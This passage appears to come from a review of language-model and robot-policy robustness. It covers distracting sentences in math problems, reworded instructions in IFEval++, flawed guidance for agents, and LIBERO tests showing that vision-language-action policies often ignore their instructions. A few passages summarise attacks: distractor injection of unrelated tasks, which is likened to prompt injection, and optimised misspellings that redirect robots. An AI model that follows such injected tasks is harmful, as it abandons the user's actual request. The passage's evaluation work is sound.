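| o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

A company that pays by the token may lose more money to the longer answers than to the errors. But a reasoning model's answers vary in length even when the question stays the same, and the table doesn't show by how much. The effect of the added sentences is therefore smaller than these percentages, by an unknown amount.

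### Tests on later models

Later studies suggest that a distractor's content matters more than its amount. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026) tested open models on logic problems that required a four-step deduction, with the necessary rules mixed in among irrelevant ones. Most models could handle 32 irrelevant rules, and several made no errors with 128, including Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The clearest exception was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, whose accuracy fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules. A solver can dismiss such a rule by checking whether it connects to the deduction, much as a planner can dismiss a fact that no action uses.

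Irrelevant numbers are harder for models to ignore when they fit the story. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added details containing exactly one number to school math problems in Bangla. In its published examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 both changed their reasoning to use the added detail, often reaching a wrong answer. *DAGGER* (2026), also in Bangla, found that the most harmful distractors gave quantities for people or things related to the subject of the question. Models trained to reason at length lost 14 to 20 percentage points of accuracy, while Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model without that training, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. Models see less Bangla than English in training, so the losses in English could be smaller.

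A distractor can reduce accuracy far more if it contains its own task. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) inserted unrelated problems, such as coding or logic exercises. R1's accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test dropped to almost zero, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained fairly accurate. The attack is close to prompt injection, since the model may be following a second request rather than misreading the first.

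On GSM-NoOp, o1-preview lost far less accuracy than GPT-4o or Phi-3-mini, but in the 2026 logic results, larger models and models trained to reason did not consistently do better. Qwen3.5 9B made no errors with 128 irrelevant rules, while the larger R1 version struggled with 64. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, and how often the strongest models still use irrelevant numbers that look useful remains to be measured.

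### Why irrelevant sentences distract models

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models learn from problems in which every detail matters. School problems rarely include numbers that the solution doesn't need, so a model can do well in training by finding an operation for every number. This would explain why models subtracted the small kiwis, and why they often treated the word "discount" as multiplication regardless of context. It explains the effect of the cat sentence less well, since that sentence contains no number.

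The same behaviour could come from the usual and sensible assumption that a speaker mentions only what is relevant. The philosopher Paul Grice set out this principle in 1975, and a reader who assumes that the donated loaves must matter is following it. If this were the whole explanation, models should stop using the extra clauses when given examples that ignore them. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this by putting eight solved GSM-NoOp problems in the prompt, each with a solution that ignored its extra clause. Llama 3 8B did no better, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. That counts against the explanation for these two models, although small models may be poor at learning from examples. If the cause is instead a habit from training, eight examples were not enough to break it.

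Another possibility is that long reasoning gives a distraction more opportunities to affect the answer. R1's response to one geometry problem grew from 2,346 tokens to 16,420 after the researchers added the hint about 175. R1 ran into contradictions, cited the problem's suggestion of an answer around 175, and answered 175. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning models generally mentioned irrelevant objects more often than the models they were built from, and the mentions were concentrated in wrong answers. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) measured attention inside a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and found that much more of it went to the distracting text when the model answered wrongly.

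These are correlations, and a model that is already struggling with a problem may return to the irrelevant text for help. Long reasoning can also help a model identify a detail as irrelevant. o1-preview lost less accuracy on GSM-NoOp than GPT-4o did, and the reasoning models in *DAGGER* were the most accurate but used about five times as many tokens.

Irrelevant text may distract a model even before it starts reasoning. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) measured how strongly models favoured the correct next word after a short piece of unrelated text. In all but one of the models, irrelevant or random text lowered the correct word's score slightly but significantly. Related text could help. Llama 3.1 8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but with "Spanish" after reading a sentence about the language of Russia. Because of this small effect, even an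 added sentence about cats could make a model fail a problem it was already close to getting wrong.

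## Rewording an instruction for a language model

People who reword a request usually aren't trying to break the model. One user asks for a blog post "with at least 400 words", another says the post should be at least 400 words long, and both expect the model to respond equally well. Someone who paraphrases a command to a robot expects the same. These users don't search for wording that makes the model fail, as an attacker does, so tests with ordinary rewordings are a better guide than attacks to what most users can expect.

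Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested 46 language models on such variants. They started from IFEval, a 2023 test of 541 prompts with requirements that a short program can check. The 25 types of requirement include a word limit, a list of banned words, and an answer entirely in capital letters. A response passes only if it meets every requirement in its prompt. Grading by program is objective, but it doesn't check whether the response is good or even about the right subject.

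The extended test, IFEval++, adds nine closely related prompts to each original, three of each kind in this table.

| Kind of change | Example, starting from "at least 400 words" | Same request? |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The post should be at least 400 words long | Yes |
| Extra requirement | At least 400 words, in plain text with a blank line between paragraphs | No, it asks for more |
| Altered requirement or task | Around 450 words | No |

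Only the rephrasings preserve meaning. Dong and colleagues call the extra requirements distractors, but a requirement such as adding blank lines is presumably something the user wants, unlike the sentence about cats in CatAttack. The program checks only the original requirements, so a model could ignore the extra one and still pass. When a requirement had nothing to adjust, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format), the researchers kept it and changed the task.

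A language model wrote the variants, and GPT-5-mini, with the grading code in its prompt, checked them. GPT-5-mini caught 2,997 of 3,000 prompts in which the researchers had planted errors. The researchers also repaired some of IFEval's own prompts, including one that told the model to repeat a text containing commas and to avoid commas.

### Passing all ten versions

Dong and colleagues score each group of prompts with a measure called reliable@k:

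reliable@k = 1 if the model's responses to all k prompts pass, and 0 otherwise

A model's score is the average over the 541 cases. With k = 1, the score uses only the original prompts and is ordinary accuracy. With k = 10, the score is the worst-case accuracy over a fixed set of ten prompts, although most of those prompts don't ask for exactly the same thing. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Original prompt | All ten prompts | Loss, as a share of the original score |
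|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models, and the very small Qwen3 0.6B was the least. The last column makes weak models look especially bad because it divides the loss by a low starting score. Qwen3 0.6B lost 35.8 percentage points, less than the 38.2 lost by the stronger Qwen2.5 7B, which fell from 73.0% to 34.8%.

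The ranking changed too. Among the 26 open models, Gemma 3 27B was 17th on the original prompts and 7th on all ten (reliable@10). That exact rank means little, since the models in second to eighth place were within 2.2 points of one another, or about 12 cases. However, two open models that scored 91.3% on the original prompts led Gemma by 7 points there and by less than 2 points on reliable@10. A developer who compared these models only by accuracy on the original prompts would overestimate the difference in how dependably they follow instructions.

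Model size doesn't fully explain the scores either. Llama 3.3 70B scored 71.0% on all ten prompts, while its predecessor of the same size, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 57.1%.

Scores for different values of k, the number of prompts per case, are not comparable. When Dong and colleagues used only rephrasings, scores kept falling until k reached about 16. Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1-mini looked about equally reliable when k was small, but GPT-4.1-mini was more reliable when k was larger.

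### Whether the failures cluster

A model can fail at least one prompt in many cases even if it rarely fails any single prompt. Suppose that GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, and that its ten responses in a case were independent. The chance of passing all ten would be

0.959¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

GPT-5 passed all ten in 78.4% of cases, compared with the 66% expected if its responses were independent. If it had passed some cases every time and failed the rest every time, the score would have stayed at 95.9%. The actual score is between these two figures, so GPT-5's failures are partly concentrated in particular cases. The pattern is stronger in weaker models. Llama 3.3 70B scored 71.0%, compared with an expected 44%, and Qwen3 0.6B scored 22.2%, compared with an expected 0.4%.

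This calculation assumes that the new prompts are as easy as the originals. If they are harder, independent responses would pass all ten less than 66% of the time, and the clustering must be stronger than it looks.

Some of the clustering comes from the type of requirement. GPT-5 passed 99.5% of individual prompts that asked for a title in double angle brackets, and all ten prompts in 97.3% of those cases. For responses entirely in capital letters, it passed 80.4% of individual prompts but all ten in only 44.0% of cases. If every prompt had had the same independent 80.4% chance of passing, GPT-5 would have passed all ten in about 11% of cases, so some all-capitals cases are evidently much harder than others. Dong and colleagues suspect that models haven't learned well which tokens contain lowercase letters. The models differed more on word limits, where GPT-5 passed all ten prompts in 88.0%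 of cases and Qwen3 32B in 40.0%.

Because failures cluster, a developer can look for weak spots by type of requirement, but a user who rewords a request that falls in one of them may well see the model fail again.

### Rewording or a harder task

The ten-prompt score mixes changes in wording with changes in the request. Dong and colleagues also scored each kind of change separately, using the original prompt and the three variants of that kind.

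| Model | Original alone | With three rephrasings | With three extra requirements | With three altered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 79.5% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% |

Three rephrasings lowered GPT-5's score by 5.5 points and Llama 3.3's by 3.2. Only these changes preserved the instruction's meaning, and their effect was much smaller than the headline figures. The other two kinds of change lowered scores more for all four models.

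Those changes can also make the task harder, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. In the blog post example, an 800-word response satisfies "at least 400" but not "around 450". A model that passes the first prompt and fails the second may simply be bad at hitting a target length. An extra requirement also gives the model more to plan for, even when it is compatible with the other requirements. To separate fragility from difficulty, the researchers would need to know how often models passed each altered prompt when it was the original prompt rather than a variant.

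Faulty prompts could also lower the scores. If 1% of the prompts were impossible to satisfy and were scattered at random, almost 10% of the ten-prompt cases would contain at least one. The checker did well on planted errors, so the real rate may be lower, although accidental errors can be harder to spot than deliberate ones. GPT-5 passed all ten prompts in more than three quarters of the cases, so most cases are clearly feasible.

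#### From 600 words to 610

A pilot experiment partly avoids the problem of difficulty. Dong and colleagues took 48 IFEval prompts with a word limit and had GPT-5-mini turn them into templates. They filled in each template with every combination of a phrase ("at least", "at most" or "around") and a multiple of ten from 50 to 800, then ran the resulting 10,944 prompts on Qwen3 8B.

Performance varied greatly with the number in the instruction. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many of the cases fail. The new limit is looser, so Qwen3 8B could have passed by repeating its earlier response, and a harder task cannot explain these failures. The same argument applies to edits that keep a known solution valid in a satisfiability problem.

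Some of the changes in the pilot also change the task. Raising "at least 600" to "at least 610" makes it slightly harder, and changing the number after "around" moves the target. Qwen3 8B was most erratic with "around", and the larger Qwen3 32B was unstable in the same way.

### Asking the same question ten times

Some of this inconsistency would appear even if nobody changed the prompt, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. The measure pass^k captures this by counting a case only if the model succeeds in all k separate runs of the same prompt.

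Dong and colleagues ran the original IFEval prompts ten times each on four models.

| Model | Original prompt, once | Same prompt, ten times | Ten different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

For the three Qwen models, the fall from repeating the same prompt was more than half as large as the fall from using ten different prompts. For Llama 3.3, it was just under a third as large. Dong and colleagues treat the two measures as complementary, using repetition to measure random variation and different prompts to measure sensitivity to the prompt.

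Subtracting one from the other would be too simple because the decoding settings differed. The repeated runs used a temperature of 1, at which the model draws each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. The runs on different prompts used greedy decoding by default, in which the model always takes the most probable token. Greedy decoding removes the random draws, but the output can still be somewhat arbitrary. When two continuations are almost equally probable, a trivial change to the prompt can determine which one the model picks, and the response may then violate a word limit.

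It is also unclear whether rewording a prompt causes more failures than repeating it. Llama 3.3 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 88.9% of cases, and all ten identical prompts in 85.6%. For Qwen3 8B the figures were 79.5% and 71.0%. Four prompts give a model fewer chances to fail than ten, so these results don't show that rewording is harmless. A fair comparison would compare four runs of one prompt with one run each of four rephrasings, at the same temperature. No one has done this yet, so much of the apparent sensitivity to wording could be ordinary variation between responses.

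The distinction affects what a user should do about a failure. If chance is the main cause, retrying the same prompt works as well as rewording it, and generating several responses and keeping one that passes the checks should help.

#### Predicting which wording will fail

If a model could predict which prompts it would fail, a system could rewrite them first. Dong and colleagues tested three ways of making this prediction with Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Given one prompt that the model followed and one that it did not, they measured how often each method ranked the followed prompt higher. Random guessing would score 50%.

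The models' ratings of their own confidence, from 0 to 9, were right 55% and 52% of the time. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the prompt is as text according to the model, did no better, at 50% and 53%. In the attacks on planners, the most damaging names likewise had no higher perplexity than random words. A model can therefore fail on a prompt whose perplexity is not unusually high.

A simple classifier used each model's internal activations from before the model started writing to predict whether the model would fail. It was right about 76% of the time with both models, so the activations contain some information about failure that the models' stated confidence does not reflect. Dong and colleagues still consider the classifier far too inaccurate to rely on.

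#### Text that the user doesn't see

A developer can also change a model's behaviour through the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's request. Dong and colleagues kept the IFEval++ prompts the same and tried six system prompts, including three that gave the model a persona. The default system prompt generally worked best, and some personas lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%. One persona clearly lowered Qwen3 8B's score but had little or no effect on Llama 3.3's. Telling the models to follow instructions carefully did not improve their scores.

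Giving an assistant a personality could make it less reliable at unrelated formatting tasks, and a test on one model may not reveal the problem in another.

### Easy questions for the models of late 2026

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and models have improved since. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, tests 18 more recent models from several companies on 544 text and image questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Some of the text questions resemble IFEval's, with strict rules about format or what to leave out.

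*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes 136 families of questions, each with an initial question and three variations that change its wording, objects or layout. The strictest score requires a model to be consistently right across both repeated attempts and variations. It therefore combines the two sources of inconsistency that pass^k and reliable@k measure separately.

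The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the strict rule they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All five reached 100% under a lenient rule that allows failed attempts as long as others succeed, so Kelly and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to inconsistency rather than a lack of ability. The difference between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models.

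These failure rates are higher than they would be for typical easy questions because of how the questions were selected. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues ran each candidate question four times on five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. They also required that a failure look absurd to an ordinary person. This selection makes sense for a test of weak spots, since questions that every model always answers correctly wouldn't expose any. But it may raise error rates more for the five models used in the selection and their close relatives than for other models.

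The result also has limited bearing on rewording, because some variations change the objects or layout of a picture, which can change the correct answer, and 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception. Longer reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text and symbols. The strict scores do show that even the best models of November 2026 can fail often when they have to be right every time, despite a small error rate on single questions.

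### Instructions that are wrong

All of these tests assume that the model should follow the text it is given. That assumption fails when an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, works from poor advice. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIRAGE, a benchmark that tests agents with such advice. The advice, which the paper calls guidance, can be a manual, a demonstration, a rule of thumb, an example retrieved from memory or a lesson from an earlier attempt. It can be incomplete, out of date or meant for a different situation.

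MIRAGE generates environments for navigation, cooking and games, and varies them along with the quality and relevance of the guidance. Fu and colleagues also used WebArena, a set of realistic tasks on websites, with noisy or underspecified instructions extracted from demonstrations. They found critical failures in current agents.

For example, an agent has to chop an onion, and its kitchen manual says to take a knife from the left-hand drawer, but someone has moved the knife to the right-hand one. If the agent keeps opening the left-hand drawer, it follows the manual but never chops the onion. IFEval++ would reward the same habit, because a model passes by doing exactly what the prompt says, however arbitrary the requirement.

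An agent therefore has to treat the goal as fixed and the guidance as evidence that its own observations can overrule. If it trusts the guidance too much, it goes to the empty drawer, and if it trusts the guidance too little, it loses the benefit of a manual that is usually right. Running the same task with good guidance, flawed guidance and no guidance would show which fault an agent has. An agent that does worse with flawed guidance than with none trusts it too much. One that gains nothing from good guidance may be ignoring it or may not have needed it.

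## Robots that succeed without using the instruction

A robot that ignores its instructions can pass any test that only rewords them. Suppose a policy has learned to put the soup in the basket whenever it sees a soup can and a basket on the table. It will do this with the same success rate whether the command is polite, misspelled or missing. This is the overstability that Jia and Liang described, and a command with a different meaning would expose it.

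### How a scene gives away the task

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, the simulation benchmark on which Wu and colleagues tested their attacks on robot instructions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed it to study how robots learn one task after another, and VLA researchers later adopted it as their standard test. Each task has a one-sentence instruction and a goal written in PDDL, such as On(bowl, plate). The simulator checks only whether the goal facts hold, so the standard for success doesn't depend on the wording of the instruction. Human operators recorded 50 demonstrations of each task for policies to imitate.

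VLA studies mostly use four suites of ten tasks each.

| Suite | What differs between its tasks |
|---|---|
| Spatial | Where the right bowl is, out of two identical ones |
| Object | Which object the robot has to move |
| Goal | Only the goal, since the objects and their positions stay the same |
| Long | Objects and skills, in tasks with longer sequences of actions |

The test tasks are nearly identical to the training tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that each test task has the same instruction, objects, surroundings and goal as in training, with starting positions shifted too little for a person to notice.

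A policy can often infer its task from the camera image. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) tested this by training a vision-language-action (VLA) model with every instruction hidden.

| Suite | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the Goal suite, all ten tasks start from the same scene. A robot that picked one of them at random would be right 10% of the time, which is about what the policy without instructions achieved.

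Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with information theory. Let H(ℓ | v) be the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ that remains after seeing the scene v. The information that the robot's actions *a* carry about the instruction, beyond what the scene already reveals, cannot exceed it:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

If every scene appears with only one instruction, the right-hand side is zero, and the policy can learn to imitate the demonstrations without using the instruction. In the Goal suite, ten instructions are equally common, so the right-hand side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the policy can get that information only from the instruction.

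Even in the Goal suite, a policy only has to tell ten fixed sentences apart, so it can treat each one as a label without understanding it. In an early result consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that policies did no better with embeddings of the task descriptions than with embeddings of task ID codes.

The problem extends beyond LIBERO. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, another simulation benchmark, Lian and colleagues measured 44.6% success without instructions and 47.8% with them.

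### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the LIBERO tasks in seven ways and tested ten VLAs, some of them variants of the same model. The table shows the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and π0, and the average drop over all ten.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | – |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 62 |
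| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 60 |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 40 |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 30 |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 30 |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 25 |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 23 |

Several models that normally succeed about 95% of the time succeeded less than 30% of the time when the camera or the starting pose changed. Some of these changes moved the camera to twice its usual distance, which is a large change for a policy trained on one viewpoint, though Fei and colleagues call the changes modest.

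Rewording the instructions caused the second-smallest average drop. A language model did the rewording, sometimes adding irrelevant context and sometimes replacing an object's name with a description. In one example, a plate became a "flat surface used for holding food", and the front of the stove became "the area designated for cooking heat adjustment". A person could take the last phrase to mean the knobs, so unclear rewording may have caused some of the failures.

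### Three explanations and two tests

Fei and colleagues considered three explanations for the small drop in OpenVLA-OFT's score. The model might understand language well enough to handle new wording. It might pick out a few keywords and ignore the rest. Or it might hardly use the instruction at all. They thought the second explanation unlikely, because replacing the keywords with descriptions made almost no difference.

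When researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate on the Object suite hardly changed. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on three models and reported the results by suite.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% → 83.2% | 98.4% → 98.2% | 94.5% → 85.0% | 97.9% → 10.0% |
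| π0.5 | 98.8% → 68.2% | 98.2% → 56.6% | 92.4% → 71.6% | 98.0% → 10.2% |
| π0 | 96.8% → 28.0% | 98.8% → 26.8% | 85.2% → 15.6% | 95.8% → 3.4% |

The two studies differ on which task suites OpenVLA-OFT needs its instruction for. Fei and colleagues report a significant loss only on the Long suite, while Fang and colleagues report by far the largest loss on Goal. The second result makes more sense, since a robot without an instruction cannot determine which of the ten Goal tasks to do.

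A blank instruction gives clear evidence only when the score stays the same, because the robot evidently didn't need the words. When the score falls, the robot may have needed their meaning, or the empty input may have disrupted a policy that was never trained on one. Either could explain π0's average of 18.5%, which also contradicts Fang and colleagues' statement that all three models keep high performance without language.

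In the second test, Fei and colleagues kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to target a different object in it. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the robots usually carried out the original task. In one case, a robot told to pick up the butter picked up the alphabet soup instead, even though it had also been trained to move the butter. Good language understanding therefore can't explain why scores stayed steady when the instructions were reworded.

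Fang and colleagues' benchmark, LIBERO-CF, assigns 50 new but feasible tasks to LIBERO scenes. They counted how often robots completed both the new task and the original one, because a low success rate on the new task could also mean that a robot tried to follow the instruction and failed.

| Model | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
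| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The instruction had some effect on π0.5, whose gripper touched the newly named object in 30.8% of runs. On the 15 tasks based on the Spatial suite, removing the old target from the scene raised the three models' average success from 20.0% to 40.0%. The models were evidently capable of more of the new tasks than they completed with the old target present, although an emptier table may also have made the tasks easier. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026) reports that π0.5 did especially badly on tasks with objects absent from its LIBERO training, with a success rate of 6.5%.

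### Reaching for where the object used to be

Zhou and colleagues also found that a robot made almost the same movements when they gave it "xxx" or a string of random letters instead of the command to put the salad dressing in the basket. It still grasped at the usual spot after they removed the bottle.

That second failure has more to do with vision than with language. The policy seems to have memorised both the task that goes with the scene and where the bottle stands. Moving the objects tests this directly. The success rates of π0 and OpenVLA, the model from which OpenVLA-OFT was developed, fell to zero once an object was more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units from its usual place. π0.5 tolerated shifts of up to about 0.4 units. In the Goal suite, it still succeeded 38% of the time after position changes, while the other two always failed.

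Changes to the task also brought success close to zero, even when the robot had learned every part of the new task. One robot could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but consistently failed when told to do both in one instruction. A robot that fails this way may still have read the instruction correctly, because carrying out two learned skills in a row is a separate ability.

### Where rewording does damage

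Other tests found that rewording instructions does a lot of harm. LIBERO-Para, a 2026 benchmark of paraphrased LIBERO instructions, measured drops of 22 to 52 points in seven VLAs. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain much of the disagreement by measuring how much each policy depends on its instruction. They gave the robot an instruction from another task in the same scene. If it still completed the original task, its success didn't depend on the instruction.

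They ran this test and a paraphrase test on three policies in all four suites. Paraphrases lowered success only where the policy depended heavily on its instruction. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 did so only in the Goal suite, where one paraphrase lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by 10.4 points. The older OpenVLA depended on its instruction in every suite, and one paraphrase lowered its success on Spatial from 85.6% to 47.6%.

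OpenVLA's result is surprising because the scenes in the Spatial suite reveal the task, so the policy could have succeeded without the instruction. It still relied on the instruction, and largely on the exact sentence from training, as a policy would if it used that sentence as a label.

One of the researchers judged that 78 of the 240 paraphrases changed the task, although all 240 had passed a check by a language model. When those 78 were removed, the estimated losses stayed within their original margins of error.

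The same explanation fits earlier results. On the final LIBERO-Plus benchmark, Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT completed 99.0% of the reworded Object tasks but only 53.2% of the reworded Goal tasks. Wu and colleagues' attacks also did by far the most damage on the Goal tasks. Similarly, optimised misspellings can redirect a robot only if it uses the instruction.

Dependence on the instruction doesn't fully explain how much paraphrasing lowers scores. LIBERO-Para also uses the Goal suite, but its paraphrases lower OpenVLA-OFT's score by about 33 points, three times the drop Li and colleagues measured there. This is probably because Li and colleagues didn't reword references to objects. LIBERO-Para rewords them in 3,222 of its 4,092 cases, judging by the breakdown in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). A robot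 may respond correctly to "bowl" but not to "dish", and this failure can't show up in a test that only uses "bowl".

### The policies of late 2026

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen considerably since the 2025 study, in which the best released model averaged 69.6%. By October 2026, published averages had reached 83.9% for VLANeXt and 85.7% for π0.5, according to *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's own runs, VLANeXt averaged about 77% and π0.5 about 86%. VLANeXt's developers chose its design by comparing LIBERO-Plus scores, so the benchmark is no longer an independent test of that model.

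Rewording an instruction still lowers success sharply when the robot needs the instruction to do the task. In the same runs, rewording lowered success on the Goal suite from 99.2% to 70.6% for π0.5 and from 97.8% to 50.2% for VLANeXt. An overall average near 85% can therefore hide a serious weakness in following instructions.

Higham and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether robots that still succeeded moved worse. For successful runs only, they measured how long each took, how much the gripper opened and closed, and how jerky the motion was. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and high jerk puts more wear on the arm.

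With a new background, π0.5's success rate on the Spatial suite fell only from 98.8% to 97.1%, but a typical task took 10.3% longer and involved 26.4% more gripper movement. After a camera change, π0.5 and VLANeXt succeeded about equally often on that suite but moved very differently.

| Spatial suite, camera changed | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Change in duration | +22.5% | +4.2% |
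| Change in average jerk | +24.1% | +3.2% |
| Change in gripper movement | +37.8% | +2.5% |

Extra gripper movement can mean that the robot dropped something and picked it up again, as π0.5 did with a bowl in one run that counted as a success. Across 63 combinations of model, suite and change, larger drops in success rate tended to come with longer and jerkier successful runs, but the correlations were only moderate (0.40 to 0.56). The comparison excludes failed runs, so it may miss some of the damage.

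Rewording the instruction affected π0.5's movements much less than changing the camera did. In two of the four suites, its successful runs were slightly shorter with the reworded instructions. But a robot that ignores its instruction can still carry out a memorised task smoothly, so smooth movement doesn't show that the robot understood the instruction.

### Two language tests, two rankings

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released policies on the reworded instructions from LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Para. Four are VLAs and two, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, are world-action models. Despite the benchmark's name, all the tests took place in LIBERO's simulated household scenes.

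| Policy | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus, reworded | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9% | 91.1% (1st) | 82.2% (1st) |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6% | 89.1% (2nd) | 70.5% (5th) |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1% | 89.0% (3rd) | 75.7% (2nd) |
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 86.0% (4th) | 71.3% (4th) |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 83.9% (5th) | 74.3% (3rd) |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 67.0% (6th) | 51.2% (6th) |

The standard scores lie within 1.6 points of one another and say almost nothing about how the policies handle new wording. The two language tests agree on the best and worst policies but not on the order in between. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement, with *d* as the difference between a policy's two ranks and *n* as the number of policies:

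ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 14) / (6 × 35) = 0.60

A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship. With only six policies, 0.60 is a rough figure. Cosmos Policy and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 are only 0.05 points apart on LIBERO-Plus, and swapping them would raise the correlation to 0.77. Wang and colleagues also consider only three of the six sets of results (π0.5, GR00T-N1.7 and FastWAM) reliable enough for strict comparison. Even among those three, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 rank in the opposite order on the two tests.

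The absolute scores are a stronger reason not to rely on one number for "language robustness", because a policy that receives no instructions could do well on one test and very badly on the other. LIBERO-Plus spreads its 1,537 reworded instructions over all four suites, with 410 of them in Goal. If the policy that Lian and colleagues trained without language did as well on these as on standard LIBERO, it would score about 70%, more than FastWAM. On LIBERO-Para, where every task comes from Goal, the same policy would score about 10%.

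A developer who compared only LIBERO-Plus scores could therefore choose a robot that ignores its instructions over one that tries to follow them. LIBERO-Para avoids this mistake, but its result depends heavily on how robots handle new names for objects, so a low score doesn't show whether a robot has trouble with unusual sentences in general.

### Testing stability and response together

A useful test of instruction following checks, in the same scenes, whether the robot keeps doing the task when only the wording changes and whether it switches tasks when the meaning changes. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding* describes a small test of this kind. It uses the ten Goal tasks, with ten starting states each, and gives the robot the original instruction, a paraphrase and the instruction for a different task. The Goal suite works well here because the robot has already learned every task in that scene,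 so if it fails to switch, a missing skill is unlikely to be the cause.

A fourth run, with the new instruction also reworded, would help distinguish a policy that follows the meaning of an instruction from one that uses sentences as labels. The second kind can switch correctly when the new instruction is one of its ten training sentences.

| Type of policy | Original task, reworded | Different task, training sentence | Different task, reworded |
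|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the instruction | Does the original task | Does the original task | Does the original task |
| Uses the sentence as a label | Often fails | Switches | Often fails |
| Follows the meaning | Does the original task | Switches | Switches |

For the two runs where the instruction gives a different task, the tester should record which task the robot completed, as Fang and colleagues did. A robot may stop doing the old task because it is following the new instruction, or only because the change disrupted its behavior. Each starting state could count as a pass only if the robot does the right task in all four runs. A robot that does the same thing whatever the instruction would then score zero, even if it always succeeds when the instruction is reworded.

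## Misspelled instructions that redirect robots and vehicles

A misspelled instruction can make a robot fail at its task or complete a different one. Completing a different task is much less likely to happen by accident, because the robot has to reach for, grasp, carry and release an object in the right order for a task that wasn't in the instruction.

### Text inside a control loop

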